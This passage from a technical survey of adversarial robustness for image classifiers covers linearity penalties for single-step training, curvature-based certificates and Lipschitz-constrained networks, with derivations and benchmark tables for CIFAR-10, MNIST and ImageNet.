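ELLE-A matches GradAlign in well under half the time. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reported 20.6% for GradAlign at 16/255, so the lower score here may reflect a difference in tuning. But noise alone does at least as well as any of the penalties at these budgets, so ELLE is mainly useful where noise fails. In 200 epochs of training on a wide residual network at 26/255, N-FGSM's accuracy under 20-step PGD collapsed to 0%, while ELLE kept 14.3%. At 8/255, where N-FGSM did not collapse, it beat ELLE by 41.9% to 39.4%. A constant linearity penalty seems to reduce robustness slightly when there is no collapse to prevent.

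Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, had earlier added an LLR-style linearisation error to single-step training. Their method, SEAT, uses this error both to choose the perturbation and to update the weights. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it reached 44.3% under AutoAttack, or 45.8% with an extra technique that stops the training loss from falling too low, compared with 46.4% for ten-step TRADES. They describe SEAT as matching ten-step training with 3% of the computation, but the figure is that low partly because SEAT trained for 30 epochs instead of 100. Per epoch, SEAT took 1.5 minutes and TRADES 13.2, a ratio of about 11%.

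### Replacing an attack or stabilising one

LLR and CURE compute the classification loss only on clean images, so the penalty has to provide all the robustness. GradAlign, ELLE and SEAT still train on adversarial examples, and their penalties make a one-step attack approximate the worst case more closely.

Penalties designed to stabilise training on an attack do poorly without that training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that GradAlign on its own didn't significantly improve robustness. This is because the penalty can be zero even when a network isn't robust. The two-pixel network's gradient points in the same direction everywhere, so its GradAlign penalty is exactly zero, yet a perturbation of 0.1 changes the predicted class. FGSM finds the worst perturbation of this network exactly, but the network has to be trained on it to become robust. LLR would still have a penalty to reduce,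 because γ is 0.157 for this network.

ELLE's penalty isn't zero for the two-pixel network, but it is computed at random points, while an attacker looks for the worst one. Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured accuracy on SVHN under 20-step PGD at 12/255. It was 32.2% after training with ELLE and FGSM together, 5.1% with ELLE alone and 0% with ordinary training. Random samples seem to be enough to detect the sudden loss of local linearity in catastrophic overfitting, but a penalty that replaces the attack has to measure nonlinearity in the dangerous directions, which is why LLR runs a search and CURE follows the sign of the gradient.

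### SORA adjusts the attack instead

SORA (Teymourian et al., 2026) sets the attack step from its curvature estimate instead of adding a penalty. The gradients used for that estimate also give early warning of collapse through PertAlign, the cosine similarity between the gradient that produces the attack and the gradient at the attacked image. In one CIFAR-10 run, PertAlign and GradAlign's cosine both began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. ELLE's measure reacted later. PertAlign takes almost no extra computation, whereas GradAlign's cosine needs an additional gradient.

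To prevent epsilon overfitting, SORA also gives every pixel value its own random step size, between zero and the current estimate of the best step. This randomness seems to matter little. On the medical images of PathMNIST, removing it lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.6% to 45.4%. Removing the adaptive step size lowered it far more.

With the same settings on every dataset, SORA was at least as robust as the other single-step methods. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it reached 18.6% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 15.5% for N-FGSM, and its clean accuracy was eight points higher. ELLE also stayed robust on the medical images, but needed more computation or memory. These results therefore weaken the case for using linearity penalties as stabilisers, though not for penalties such as LLR that replace adversarial examples.

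## Certificates from bounded gradients and bounded curvature

A certificate is a radius around an input within which no perturbation can change the predicted class. The penalties described so far make attacks harder on average but don't guarantee such a radius for any particular image. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, derived one from the gradients of the class scores. Their theorem requires the largest gradient anywhere in a ball around the image, which is much harder to obtain than the gradient at the image itself. Later methods avoid this difficulty by bounding the curvature of the scores.

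### The margin divided by the steepest slope

Let c be the predicted class, and let mⱼ be the score of c minus the score of another class j. The prediction stays the same as long as every one of these margins is positive. For a ball of radius R around the image x, in the attacker's norm ℓp, let Gⱼ(R) be the largest dual norm that the gradient of mⱼ reaches anywhere in the ball. The theorem guarantees that the predicted class does not change within the radius

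α = min( R, min over j ≠ c of mⱼ(x) / Gⱼ(R) )

The proof follows the straight line from x to x + δ and adds up the slope along the way:

mⱼ(x + δ) = mⱼ(x) + ∫₀¹ ∇mⱼ(x + tδ)·δ dt

By Hölder's inequality, the product under the integral is never below −‖∇mⱼ(x + tδ)‖_q ‖δ‖_p. If δ is no longer than R, the whole line lies inside the ball, so

mⱼ(x + δ) ≥ mⱼ(x) − Gⱼ(R) ‖δ‖_p

The right-hand side is positive when δ is shorter than mⱼ(x)/Gⱼ(R). The cap at R is needed because Gⱼ(R) bounds gradients only inside the ball.

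For a linear classifier, the gradient is the same everywhere, so R can be arbitrarily large and the certificate equals the true distance to an error. In the two-pixel network from the first section, the margin of class A is ln 3, or 1.10, and its gradient is (4, −8). The certified radius is 1.10/12 = 0.092 for an ℓ∞ attacker and 1.10/8.94 = 0.123 for an ℓ2 attacker.

When the margin is curved, the bound on its slope depends on the distance R over which it must hold. For example, suppose changing a single pixel by t gives the margin m(t) = 1 − t − t². The slope has size 1 at the image and at most 1 + 2R within a distance R of it.

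| R | Margin divided by steepest slope | Certified radius |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The best R is the one at which the two quantities are equal, which Hein and Andriushchenko find by binary search. Here it gives 0.5, while the prediction actually changes at t = 0.618. Dividing the margin by the slope at the image alone would give 1, which is too large to be a certificate.

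### The cross-Lipschitz penalty and what it leaves out

The theorem suggests two goals for training: large margins and small gradient differences between classes. The cross-entropy loss already increases the margins. For the gradients, Hein and Andriushchenko add the cross-Lipschitz penalty, an average over n training images and all pairs of the K classes:

Ω = (1/(nK²)) · Σᵢ Σₖ Σₗ ‖∇fₖ(xᵢ) − ∇fₗ(xᵢ)‖₂²

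where fₖ is the score of class k. Expanding the square shows how this relates to the Jacobian penalty. For each image, Ω is 2/K times the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian after subtracting the average row from every row. It is therefore zero when all the rows are identical, a case in which the Jacobian penalty is needlessly strict.

The exact penalty made training a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 ten times slower. The random estimate that Hoffman and colleagues used for the Jacobian should work here too, provided the entries of the random vector sum to zero.

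However, the penalty acts on gradients at the training images, while the certificate depends on the largest gradient in a ball around a test image. Even a penalty of zero therefore guarantees no particular radius. For example, the margin m(t) = cos(10t) equals 1 and has zero slope at the image (t = 0), but the prediction changes at t = 0.157. With m(t) = cos(1000t), it changes at t = 0.00157. CURE gives no certificate either, because it measures curvature along only one direction near each training image.

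### Models for which the largest gradient has a bound

Hein and Andriushchenko bounded Gⱼ(R) for two kinds of model, both for ℓ2 attackers. The first is a kernel classifier, whose scores are weighted sums of Gaussian bumps centred on the training images. The squared gradient norm is then a sum over pairs of training images, and each term has a simple upper bound within the ball. Adding these bounds is pessimistic because different terms peak at different points. It is also slow. MNIST's 60,000 training images form 3.6 billion ordered pairs, so the researchers computed certificates only for the best hyperparameters.

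The second is a network with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function σ whose slope always increases, such as softplus. Let uᵣ be the input weights of hidden unit r, and aᵣ the difference between its output weights for the two classes. Leaving out biases, the squared gradient norm at a point y is

Σᵣ Σₛ aᵣaₛ (uᵣ·uₛ) σ′(uᵣ·y) σ′(uₛ·y)

Only the slopes σ′ depend on y. Within the ball, uᵣ·y stays between uᵣ·x − R‖uᵣ‖ and uᵣ·x + R‖uᵣ‖, which limits the values each slope can take. Using the largest possible slope in each positive term and the smallest in each negative term gives an upper bound. In deeper networks, the same method would have to treat almost every path from input to output separately.

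It is simpler to bound the gradient over the whole input space by multiplying the norms of the two layers' weights. This gives a global Lipschitz constant, the subject of the next section. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out that a classifier with a known constant can be certified in a single forward pass. But the certified radius is smaller than with a local bound. For networks with 1,024 hidden units, Hein and Andriushchenko report the global certificate as a fraction of the local one, averaged over test images.

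| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No regularisation | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Dropout | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Weight decay | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | 0.21 | 0.17 |

On MNIST, the local bound helps the penalised network most, making its certificate almost five times as large. This makes sense because the penalty flattens the scores near the data but lets them be steep elsewhere.

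On MNIST, the penalty increased the certified radii, with similar or better clean accuracy. Training on adversarial examples also increased the radii. On CIFAR-10, the penalty's certificates were not significantly better than those with weight decay or dropout, perhaps because a network with one hidden layer does badly on that dataset anyway. On German traffic signs, the penalty and weight decay gave slightly larger certificates than dropout, but dropout had much better clean accuracy.

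The paper also gives upper limits on the true distance, using an attack that treats the scores as linear around the image. For one MNIST digit, the attack succeeded with an ℓ2 change of 2.6 on the penalised network, 1.2 on the one with weight decay and 1.1 on the one with dropout. On the 32-layer residual network, which had no certificate, the penalty increased the distance found by the attack two- to threefold and slightly reduced clean accuracy. This is weak evidence of robustness, since the attack uses gradients only at the original image. An iterative attack would probably find closer adversarial examples, especially in a deep network.

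### How bounded curvature makes the search solvable

If the curvature of the margin never exceeds L in any direction, the gradient norm can grow by at most L per unit of distance, so within distance R of the image it is at most its value at the image plus LR. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, make stronger use of such a bound by searching directly for the nearest adversarial example.

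This is the point x′ closest to x at which the margin m over some wrong class is zero. For a deep network, an ordinary search may stop at a point that only looks closest, which proves nothing. Singla and Feizi therefore drop the requirement that the margin be zero, and add the margin to the objective with a weight η:

d(η) = min over x′ of [ ½‖x′ − x‖² + η·m(x′) ]

At the nearest adversarial example, the margin is zero, so the bracket equals half the squared distance. The bracket's minimum, d(η), can't be larger than that, so the distance is at least √(2d(η)) for any η.

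The curvature bound makes it possible to find this minimum reliably. The Hessian of the bracket is I + ηH, where H is the Hessian of the margin. If no eigenvalue of H is ever below −L, the bracket is convex for η between 0 and 1/L, so gradient descent reaches its global minimum. An outer search then finds the best η by bisection.

For the margin 1 − t − t², L is 2. Setting η to 0.1 proves a radius of 0.43. The best value of η, 0.276, proves a radius of 0.618, which is the exact distance to the decision boundary. For η above 0.5, the bracket has no minimum.

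If the solution has a margin of exactly zero, that solution is the nearest adversarial example and the certificate can't be improved. With fairly strong curvature penalties, this happened for 44% of MNIST test images in a two-layer network, 23% in a three-layer network and 20% in a four-layer network.

### Why the activation function has to be smooth

The method needs a finite L, which ReLU networks don't have, because their gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. The softplus function (1/β)·ln(1 + e^(βz)) approaches ReLU as β increases, but its largest second derivative is β/4, which grows without limit. For two-layer ReLU networks, Singla and Feizi avoided this problem by bounding the margin from below with a quadratic function within a ball, but they did not extend the approach to deeper networks.

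Sigmoid and ordinary softplus work well for certificates because their second derivatives never exceed 0.096 and 0.25, respectively. Yu and colleagues measured the highest accuracy under attack when the maximum second derivative was between 4 and 10, so the activation functions that give the best certificates may not give the best robustness in practice.

To bound the curvature, Singla and Feizi write the Hessian of a score as a sum with one term per hidden layer:

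H = Σ Bᵀ · diag(F ⊙ σ″(z)) · B

Here B contains the derivatives of the layer's inputs z with respect to the pixels, F contains the derivatives of the score with respect to the layer's outputs, and ⊙ is entrywise multiplication. Limits on σ′ and σ″ and the norms of the weight matrices bound every factor. The resulting bound K depends on the weights and the pair of classes but not on the image, so it holds over the whole input space. For two-layer networks, a more careful calculation gives a tighter bound.

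### Penalising the proved bound

The training loss adds γK to the cross-entropy. This term penalizes the same quantity that the certificate uses, so it covers the regions around test images, whereas the cross-Lipschitz penalty acts only at training images. It also requires no differentiation with respect to the input. Training needs only the largest singular value of each weight matrix, which one step of power iteration per update is enough to track.

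Singla and Feizi trained fully connected sigmoid networks with 1,024 units per layer on MNIST. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified ℓ2 radius above 0.5. The penalised networks in this table used a penalty weight γ of 0.01 and trained only on clean images.

| Layers | Training | Clean | Under PGD | Certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
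| 2 | Ordinary | 98.4% | 76.3% | 54.2% |
| 2 | Curvature penalty | 98.1% | 88.8% | 83.5% |
| 2 | PGD training | 98.8% | 96.3% | 93.4% |
| 3 | Ordinary | 98.4% | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| 3 | Curvature penalty | 97.7% | 91.5% | 88.3% |
| 3 | PGD training | 98.8% | 96.1% | 0.0% |
| 4 | Ordinary | 98.4% | 83.3% | 0.0% |
| 4 | Curvature penalty | 97.4% | 91.7% | 89.6% |
| 4 | PGD training | 98.8% | 96.3% | 0.0% |

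Among the deeper networks, only those trained with the penalty receive certificates, and they receive many. The curvature bound is too loose to prove anything about the others, but that doesn't make them fragile, since PGD training gives the highest accuracy under attack at every depth. Networks trained with the penalty are 4 to 8 points less accurate under PGD than adversarially trained ones, but they come with guarantees.

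The penalty helps partly by making the bound tighter. In three-layer networks also trained on adversarial examples, raising γ from 0 to 0.01 cut the average proved bound on curvature from 3,295 to 8.7, while the largest curvature measured at test images fell from 19.2 to 2.0. The bound therefore went from about 170 times the measured curvature to about 4 times.

Combining the penalty with adversarial examples gave the best certified accuracies of 95.6%, 95.0% and 93.4% for networks with two, three and four layers. At a larger radius of 1.58, it certified 69.8% of images with a two-layer softplus network and 53.2% with a four-layer one, while two earlier methods of certified training reached at most 45%.

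By default, the certificates cover only the class with the second-highest score, and the boundary with another class could be closer. The certified radii are also small compared with the ℓ2 distances of up to 8.4 that the usual ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 allows on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 14.1% to 26.5% for two-layer networks and from 0% to 21.1% for four-layer networks, but none of these networks classified much more than half of the clean images correctly.

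### Curvature bounds built layer by layer

Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, made curvature certificates easier to compute and extended them to more kinds of network. They replace the optimisation with a formula of the same form as the lower bound behind CURE. If g is the gradient of the margin at x, the margin stays positive for all perturbations shorter than

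r = ( √(‖g‖² + 2L·m(x)) − ‖g‖ ) / L

and the smallest such r over all the wrong classes is the certificate. CURE's bound assumes a quadratic loss, whereas L here limits the curvature everywhere. For the margin 1 − t − t², the formula again gives 0.618. With a loose L, Singla and Feizi's optimisation can prove a larger radius, because it uses the actual scores away from x, but the formula needs only one gradient per wrong class.

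The formula also shows when bounding curvature is worthwhile. If the margin is 1 and the gradient norm is 1 at the image and at most 2 everywhere, the Lipschitz certificate is 0.5, and the curvature certificate is larger whenever L is below 4.

To obtain L, the researchers treat the network as a chain of functions. If an inner function has slope at most S₁ and curvature at most L₁, and the next function has slope at most S₂ and curvature at most L₂, then in the ℓ2 norm the curvature of the combination is at most

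L₁S₂ + L₂S₁²

The outer function's slope multiplies the inner function's curvature, and the inner function stretches distances before the outer one is applied, which magnifies the outer one's curvature. The curvature bound can therefore grow quickly with depth. If every layer has slope 2 and curvature 1, the bound is 6 for two layers, 28 for three and 120 for four. If every slope is at most 1, the layers' curvature bounds add, giving 2, 3 and 4. Entesari and colleagues reduce the growth by estimating the slope of several layers together, which gives a tighter bound than multiplying their separate slopes.

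Their method handles convolutional and residual layers, where Singla and Feizi's method either would be too slow to be practical or does not apply. It also works in any ℓp norm and requires only that the gradient change at a bounded rate, not that a second derivative exist. On a six-layer MNIST network, it gave larger certified radii than the 2020 bound.

They then trained CIFAR-10 networks with L as the penalty. The comparison method, CRM, trains for large certificates based on Lipschitz constants. The last three columns show certified accuracy at ℓ2 radii of 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42.

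| Network | Training | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional | Ordinary | 80.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Convolutional | CRM | 58.6% | 36.3% | 18.4% | 7.4% |
| Convolutional | Curvature penalty | 61.2% | 49.5% | 33.4% | 17.0% |
| Fully connected | Ordinary | 61.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fully connected | CRM | 60.6% | 42.7% | 24.8% | 12.6% |
| Fully connected | Curvature penalty | 62.1% | 52.1% | 40.8% | 29.2% |

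The curvature penalty beats CRM in every column. It does not lower the fully connected network's clean accuracy, but the convolutional network loses 19 points and ends up no better than the fully connected one. Adding the penalty to a third network, built so that its Lipschitz constant is at most 1, raised certified accuracy at the largest radius from 26.5% to 31.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 57.2% to 53.2%.

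At small radii, certified accuracy is close to true robust accuracy. One fully connected network had a certified accuracy of 47.2% at 36/255 and an accuracy of 48.5% under PGD, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two. The paper also introduces attack certificates, which use the curvature bound to prove that a successful perturbation of a given size exists. For this network, they give an upper bound of 49.7% on robust accuracy, which is looser than the 48.5% from running PGD.

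### How far these methods reach

The networks in the 2024 CIFAR-10 experiments had at most eight layers and between 0.7 and 4 million parameters, compared with 36.5 million parameters in the wide residual network on which Noack and colleagues tested the Jacobian penalty. Neither curvature paper reports results on ImageNet, where gradient penalties have come fairly close to adversarial training.

*Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) extends the compositional bounds by one order, to bound how fast the Hessian can change. A certificate can then use the true gradient and Hessian at the image and needs a worst-case bound only for the cubic remainder. This should help most where the global curvature bound is much larger than the curvature near the image, as in the unpenalised networks above. The bound covers only smooth, fully connected networks,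 a narrower class than the one Entesari and colleagues handle.

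## Global Lipschitz constraints compared with local penalties

A network's global Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of a change in its class scores to the change in the input that caused it, over all possible inputs. An upper bound on this constant gives a certificate for every image, whereas Hein and Andriushchenko bound the gradient separately in a ball around each image. But requiring the bound to hold everywhere reduces accuracy, and the usual way of computing it can make the certificates far too small.

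### From layer norms to a certified radius

The usual bound multiplies the constants of the layers. If a layer f has constant L_f and the next layer g has constant L_g, then f turns an input change of length r into a change of at most L_f·r, and g turns that into a change of at most L_g·L_f·r. In the ℓ2 norm, the constant of a linear layer is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, and the constant of a ReLU layer is 1. A network with K linear layers therefore has

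L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_K‖

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) gives similar rules for other components. Adding two branches adds their constants, so a residual layer x + f(x) has a constant of at most 1 + L_f. After training, batch normalisation multiplies each channel by a fixed number, and its constant is the largest of these numbers in absolute value.

They also turn L into a certificate. Suppose a perturbation δ changes the vector of scores by Δ, which then has length at most L‖δ‖₂. The margin of the predicted class c over another class j falls by Δⱼ − Δ_c. This is the product of Δ with a vector that has 1 for class j, −1 for class c and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the margin can't fall by more than √2·L‖δ‖₂. If M is the margin over the runner-up, the prediction stays the same within the radius

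r = M / (√2 · L)

In the two-pixel network from the first section, the margin is 1.10 and the spectral norm of the Jacobian is 6.61, so the certified radius is 0.118. The true distance to an error is slightly larger, 0.123, because the direction that changes the scores most is not quite the direction that changes their difference most.

### When the product is a hundred times too large

Two successive linear layers, diag(10, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 10), each have a spectral norm of 10, so the product of their norms bounds the Lipschitz constant at 100. But the first layer multiplies x₁ by 10 and x₂ by 0.1, and the second reverses both changes. The output equals the input, so the true constant is 1, and every certified radius based on the product is 100 times smaller than it could be. The product is exact only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer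 stretches most.

Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, as *LiST* (2026) notes. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) derives a provably tighter bound than the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, but evaluating it for every pair of classes requires a lot of computation when the network is very deep or there are many classes.

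Tsuzuku and colleagues measured the looseness on a small MNIST network. With ordinary training, the product was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find anywhere, which was only 1.13 times the steepest slope near a typical image. Almost all of the looseness therefore came from multiplying the layers, and very little from using a global constant instead of a local one. After training to keep the product small, the ratios were 1.42 and 1.02, and the median certified radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02.

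### Parseval networks and Lipschitz-margin training

An early attempt to control the product was a penalty on each weight matrix. Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, used (β/2)‖WᵀW − I‖², which is zero when W is orthogonal, with all its singular values equal to 1. Minimising this fully after each weight update would take too long, so they took a single step:

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW

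The step changes a singular value s to s + βs(1 − s²), which pulls it towards 1. With the CIFAR setting of β = 0.0003, one step moves a singular value of 2 only to 1.998, so the constraint holds only approximately. In residual layers, a weighted average of the branches replaces their sum, which keeps the layer's Lipschitz constant at or below 1 if each branch's constant is.

On CIFAR-10, under FGSM perturbations with about 1% of the image's ℓ2 norm, a wide residual network was 81.8% accurate with Parseval training and 76.6% without it. At about 2.2% of the norm, accuracy was 69.1% with Parseval training and 67.2% without it, while single-step adversarial training reached 84.9%. FGSM was the only attack, and the paper reports no certified radii.

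Tsuzuku and colleagues got much worse results with a stronger test, training wide residual networks on SVHN and running the Carlini–Wagner attack on them. The last three columns show accuracy at ℓ2 perturbations of the given size.

| Training | Clean | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight decay | 98.3% | 72.4% | 21.0% | 2.0% |
| Parseval network | 98.3% | 71.4% | 17.9% | 0.9% |
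| Spectral norm penalty | 98.3% | 73.7% | 20.4% | 1.4% |
| Lipschitz-margin training | 96.4% | 86.9% | 55.1% | 17.7% |

Parseval training does no better than weight decay here. Tsuzuku and colleagues say this is because the batch-normalisation layers can scale the signal back up and cancel the constraint on the weights, and because nothing in the method enlarges the margins.

Their own method addresses both problems. It includes batch normalisation in the estimate of L, and during training it adds √2·cL to the score of every wrong class before computing the loss. A low loss then requires the correct class's original score to exceed the others by enough to certify a radius of c. Like Singla and Feizi's curvature penalty, the method tracks the spectral norms with one step of power iteration per update, which takes about as much computation as one extra image in the batch.

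The certificates were still small. The median radius on SVHN was 0.029, although the network kept more than half its accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.5. The attack ran only 100 iterations from a single start, so the accuracies in the table may also be somewhat too high.

### A class for inputs without a certificate

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, put the certificate into the classifier itself. Their GloRo networks have an extra class, ⊥, for images that the network can't certify at radius ε. If class c has the highest score, the score of the extra class is

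s_⊥ = max over j ≠ c of [ sⱼ + (Kⱼ + K_c)ε ]

where Kⱼ bounds the Lipschitz constant of the score for class j. This is the lead that a rival could gain within distance ε. If c still has the highest score, no perturbation of that size can change the prediction. Training uses the ordinary cross-entropy with ⊥ as an answer that is never correct, so it rewards predictions that are both right and certified.

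On CIFAR-10, GloRo reached 58.4% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 (0.14), compared with 51.3% for the best earlier method with a deterministic guarantee. Its clean accuracy was 77.0%, and its accuracy under PGD was 69.2%. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, reached 64.2% certified accuracy, but its guarantee holds only with high probability. Certifying the whole test set took more than ten hours with smoothing and 0.4 seconds with GloRo.

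Leino and colleagues also prove that a global Lipschitz constant can, in principle, certify any set of points that local constants can. Suppose local constants certify a set of points at radius ε. Any two of these points with different classes must be more than 2ε apart, since otherwise their midpoint would belong to both classes. A classifier can then give every input the class of its nearest point in the set and use the distance to the boundary between classes as its score. This score has slope 1 almost everywhere and exceeds ε at each point in the set, so the global constant certifies them all. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a function.

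The certificates are valid only if the computed L is an upper bound. Power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping early gives a constant that is too small and radii that are too large. *Lipschitz Thinking* describes a formal analysis of a GloRo-style certifier that found exploitable flaws in the published GloRo code. In one demonstration, a model had certificates for 98.42% of the MNIST test set at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded on more images than the certificates allow. Methods such as Gram iteration approach the norm from above, so stopping early still gives an upper bound.

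### The absolute value function

Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, objected that a small product rules out some very simple functions. The absolute value |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and a ReLU network can compute it as

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The input weights are (1, −1) and the output weights are (1, 1). Each set has an ℓ2 norm of √2, so the product bound is 2.

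No other choice of weights gives a smaller product bound in the ℓ∞ norm. The proof uses the total change in a function's slope along a line plus the size of its slope at both ends. For |x|, this sum is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. Huster and colleagues show that the sum is at most 2k for a ReLU network with a product bound of k, so k must be at least 2. A sine wave also has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its slope keeps changing, so no finite product bound is enough to approximate it over the whole line.

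They extend the result to the ℓ2 norm by claiming that a matrix's ℓ2 norm never exceeds its ℓ∞ norm. This is false, since a single column with entries 1 and 1 has an ℓ2 norm of √2 and an ℓ∞ norm of 1. The conclusion for |x| still holds, though. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) proves that if every layer has a spectral norm of at most 1 and the activation function is monotonic, like ReLU, a network with a gradient norm of 1 almost everywhere must be linear. Each layer can only preserve or shrink the gradient during backpropagation, and an inactive ReLU removes part of it.

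Huster and colleagues saw signs of this limit in practice. When they penalised the product in MNIST networks, strengthening the penalty beyond some point reduced clean accuracy without enlarging the certified region. The certificates were as weak on training data as on test data, which suggests underfitting.

They attribute the problem to the networks and the bound rather than to Lipschitz functions as such. For 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the nearest image of another class is at least 4.58 away in the ℓ2 norm, so some Lipschitz function certifies those images at a radius of 2.29. They expect the function in their proof to generalise poorly.

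### Replies to the objection

Anil and colleagues replaced ReLU with an activation that sorts its inputs in groups. With groups of two, it outputs the larger value first. Sorting only rearranges the values, so it never shrinks the gradient. To compute |x|, a network can feed x/√2 and −x/√2 into the sorting unit, which returns |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2, and then combine them with weights 1/√2 and −1/√2. Both layers have a spectral norm of 1, so the product bound is 1, which is exactly the Lipschitz constant of |x|.

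"Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation" proves that networks with sorting activations can approximate any scalar 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region. The proof constrains the ℓ∞ norms of all layers after the first, and the paper leaves open whether it also works with spectral norms throughout. The paper also fits seven-layer 1-Lipschitz networks to cones in 256 dimensions, where the best possible score is 1. The networks scored 0.53 with ReLU, 0.93 with sorting in pairs and 1.00 with sorting the whole layer. GloRo networks also did substantially better with sorting in pairs than with ReLU.

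ReLU itself works if the layer has a suitable shortcut. *Lipschitz Thinking* lists a residual layer of the form

x − (2/‖θ‖²) · θᵀ ReLU(θx + b)

where ‖θ‖ is the spectral norm. The layer's Jacobian is I − 2θᵀDθ/‖θ‖², where D has ones for active units and zeros for the rest, and its eigenvalues always lie between −1 and 1. With a single input, θ = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2ReLU(x), which is −|x|. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) generalises this, proving that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any scalar 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region. For functions with several outputs, such as the scores of a classifier, the question seems to be open.

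The constraint also rules out fewer classifiers than it may seem to, because dividing all the scores of an ordinary ReLU network by its Lipschitz constant gives a constant of 1 and leaves every prediction unchanged. The rescaled margins may be tiny, however, so the choice of loss matters a great deal. *Lipschitz Thinking* describes a cross-entropy loss that subtracts an offset from the correct class's score and divides all the scores by a temperature. A higher temperature improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy.

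### Layers that are orthogonal by construction

Most recent methods build the constraint into each layer instead of adding a penalty. Orthogonal matrices are popular because they preserve the length of every vector. This excludes layers like diag(10, 0.1) and makes the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants exact for a chain of linear layers. If only the largest singular value were capped at 1, the others could shrink, and the network would then lose margin without gaining a better certificate.

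One construction trains an unconstrained matrix θ and uses exp(θ − θᵀ) as the weights. The result is orthogonal for every θ, and for a 2-by-2 matrix it is a rotation. Convolutions are harder to constrain, and several methods transform the image into frequencies and use a separate constrained matrix for each frequency. The extra computation happens mainly during training. *LipSSD* (2026), an object detector with Lipschitz constraints, took about twice as long to train as an unconstrained detector but was no slower to run once trained, because ordinary convolutions can use the learned weights.

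Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, keep the weight matrices orthogonal through the optimiser. Each update multiplies a weight matrix by the exponential of a small matrix, which rotates it slightly. Because the updates are small, the first few terms of the exponential's series are usually enough, and a full correction once per epoch removes the accumulated error.

They also avoid convolutions. They prove that, if the image wraps around at its edges, a convolution on one channel preserves lengths only if it shifts the image, possibly with a change of sign. Their network therefore shifts some channels by one pixel and uses orthogonal matrices for the mixing. This made it practical to train networks with up to two billion parameters in low-precision arithmetic. *Lipschitz Thinking* cautions that whether the Lipschitz constant is valid then depends on the numerical precision of the whole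 training process.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

LipNeXt has most of the highest certified accuracies for Lipschitz-constrained networks. BRONet, from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), comes closest. Hu and colleagues report these results for CIFAR-10. AOL is a 2022 method with nearly orthogonal layers. The extra data are images from a diffusion model.

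| Network | Extra data | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AOL | No | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Certified accuracy at 36/255 has risen considerably since GloRo's 58.4%, and is now far above the 52.1% that Entesari and colleagues reached with curvature bounds in 2024. Much of the improvement comes from data. Generated images add 10 points to BRONet's certified accuracy at 72/255, while switching from BRONet to the much larger LipNeXt adds about one point. At 108/255 without extra data, the older AOL still has the highest certified accuracy, but its clean accuracy is much lower.

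On ImageNet, the largest LipNeXt reached 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 and 57.0% clean accuracy. BRONet's certified accuracy at that radius was 40.7% with generated data and 37.6% without it. At a radius of 1, a separately trained LipNeXt with 41.0% clean accuracy reached 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 14.2% for the earlier LiResNet. Results kept improving as networks widened. On a subset of 400 classes, quadrupling the width raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%.

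These radii are small by the standards of adversarial training. A CIFAR-10 certificate at 108/255 in the ℓ2 norm covers ℓ∞ perturbations only up to about 1.9/255, less than a quarter of the usual 8/255. An ℓ2 radius of 1 on a 224 by 224 colour photograph covers ℓ∞ perturbations up to about 0.66/255. Leino and colleagues found the ℓ∞ version of the product bound too loose to be a good alternative.

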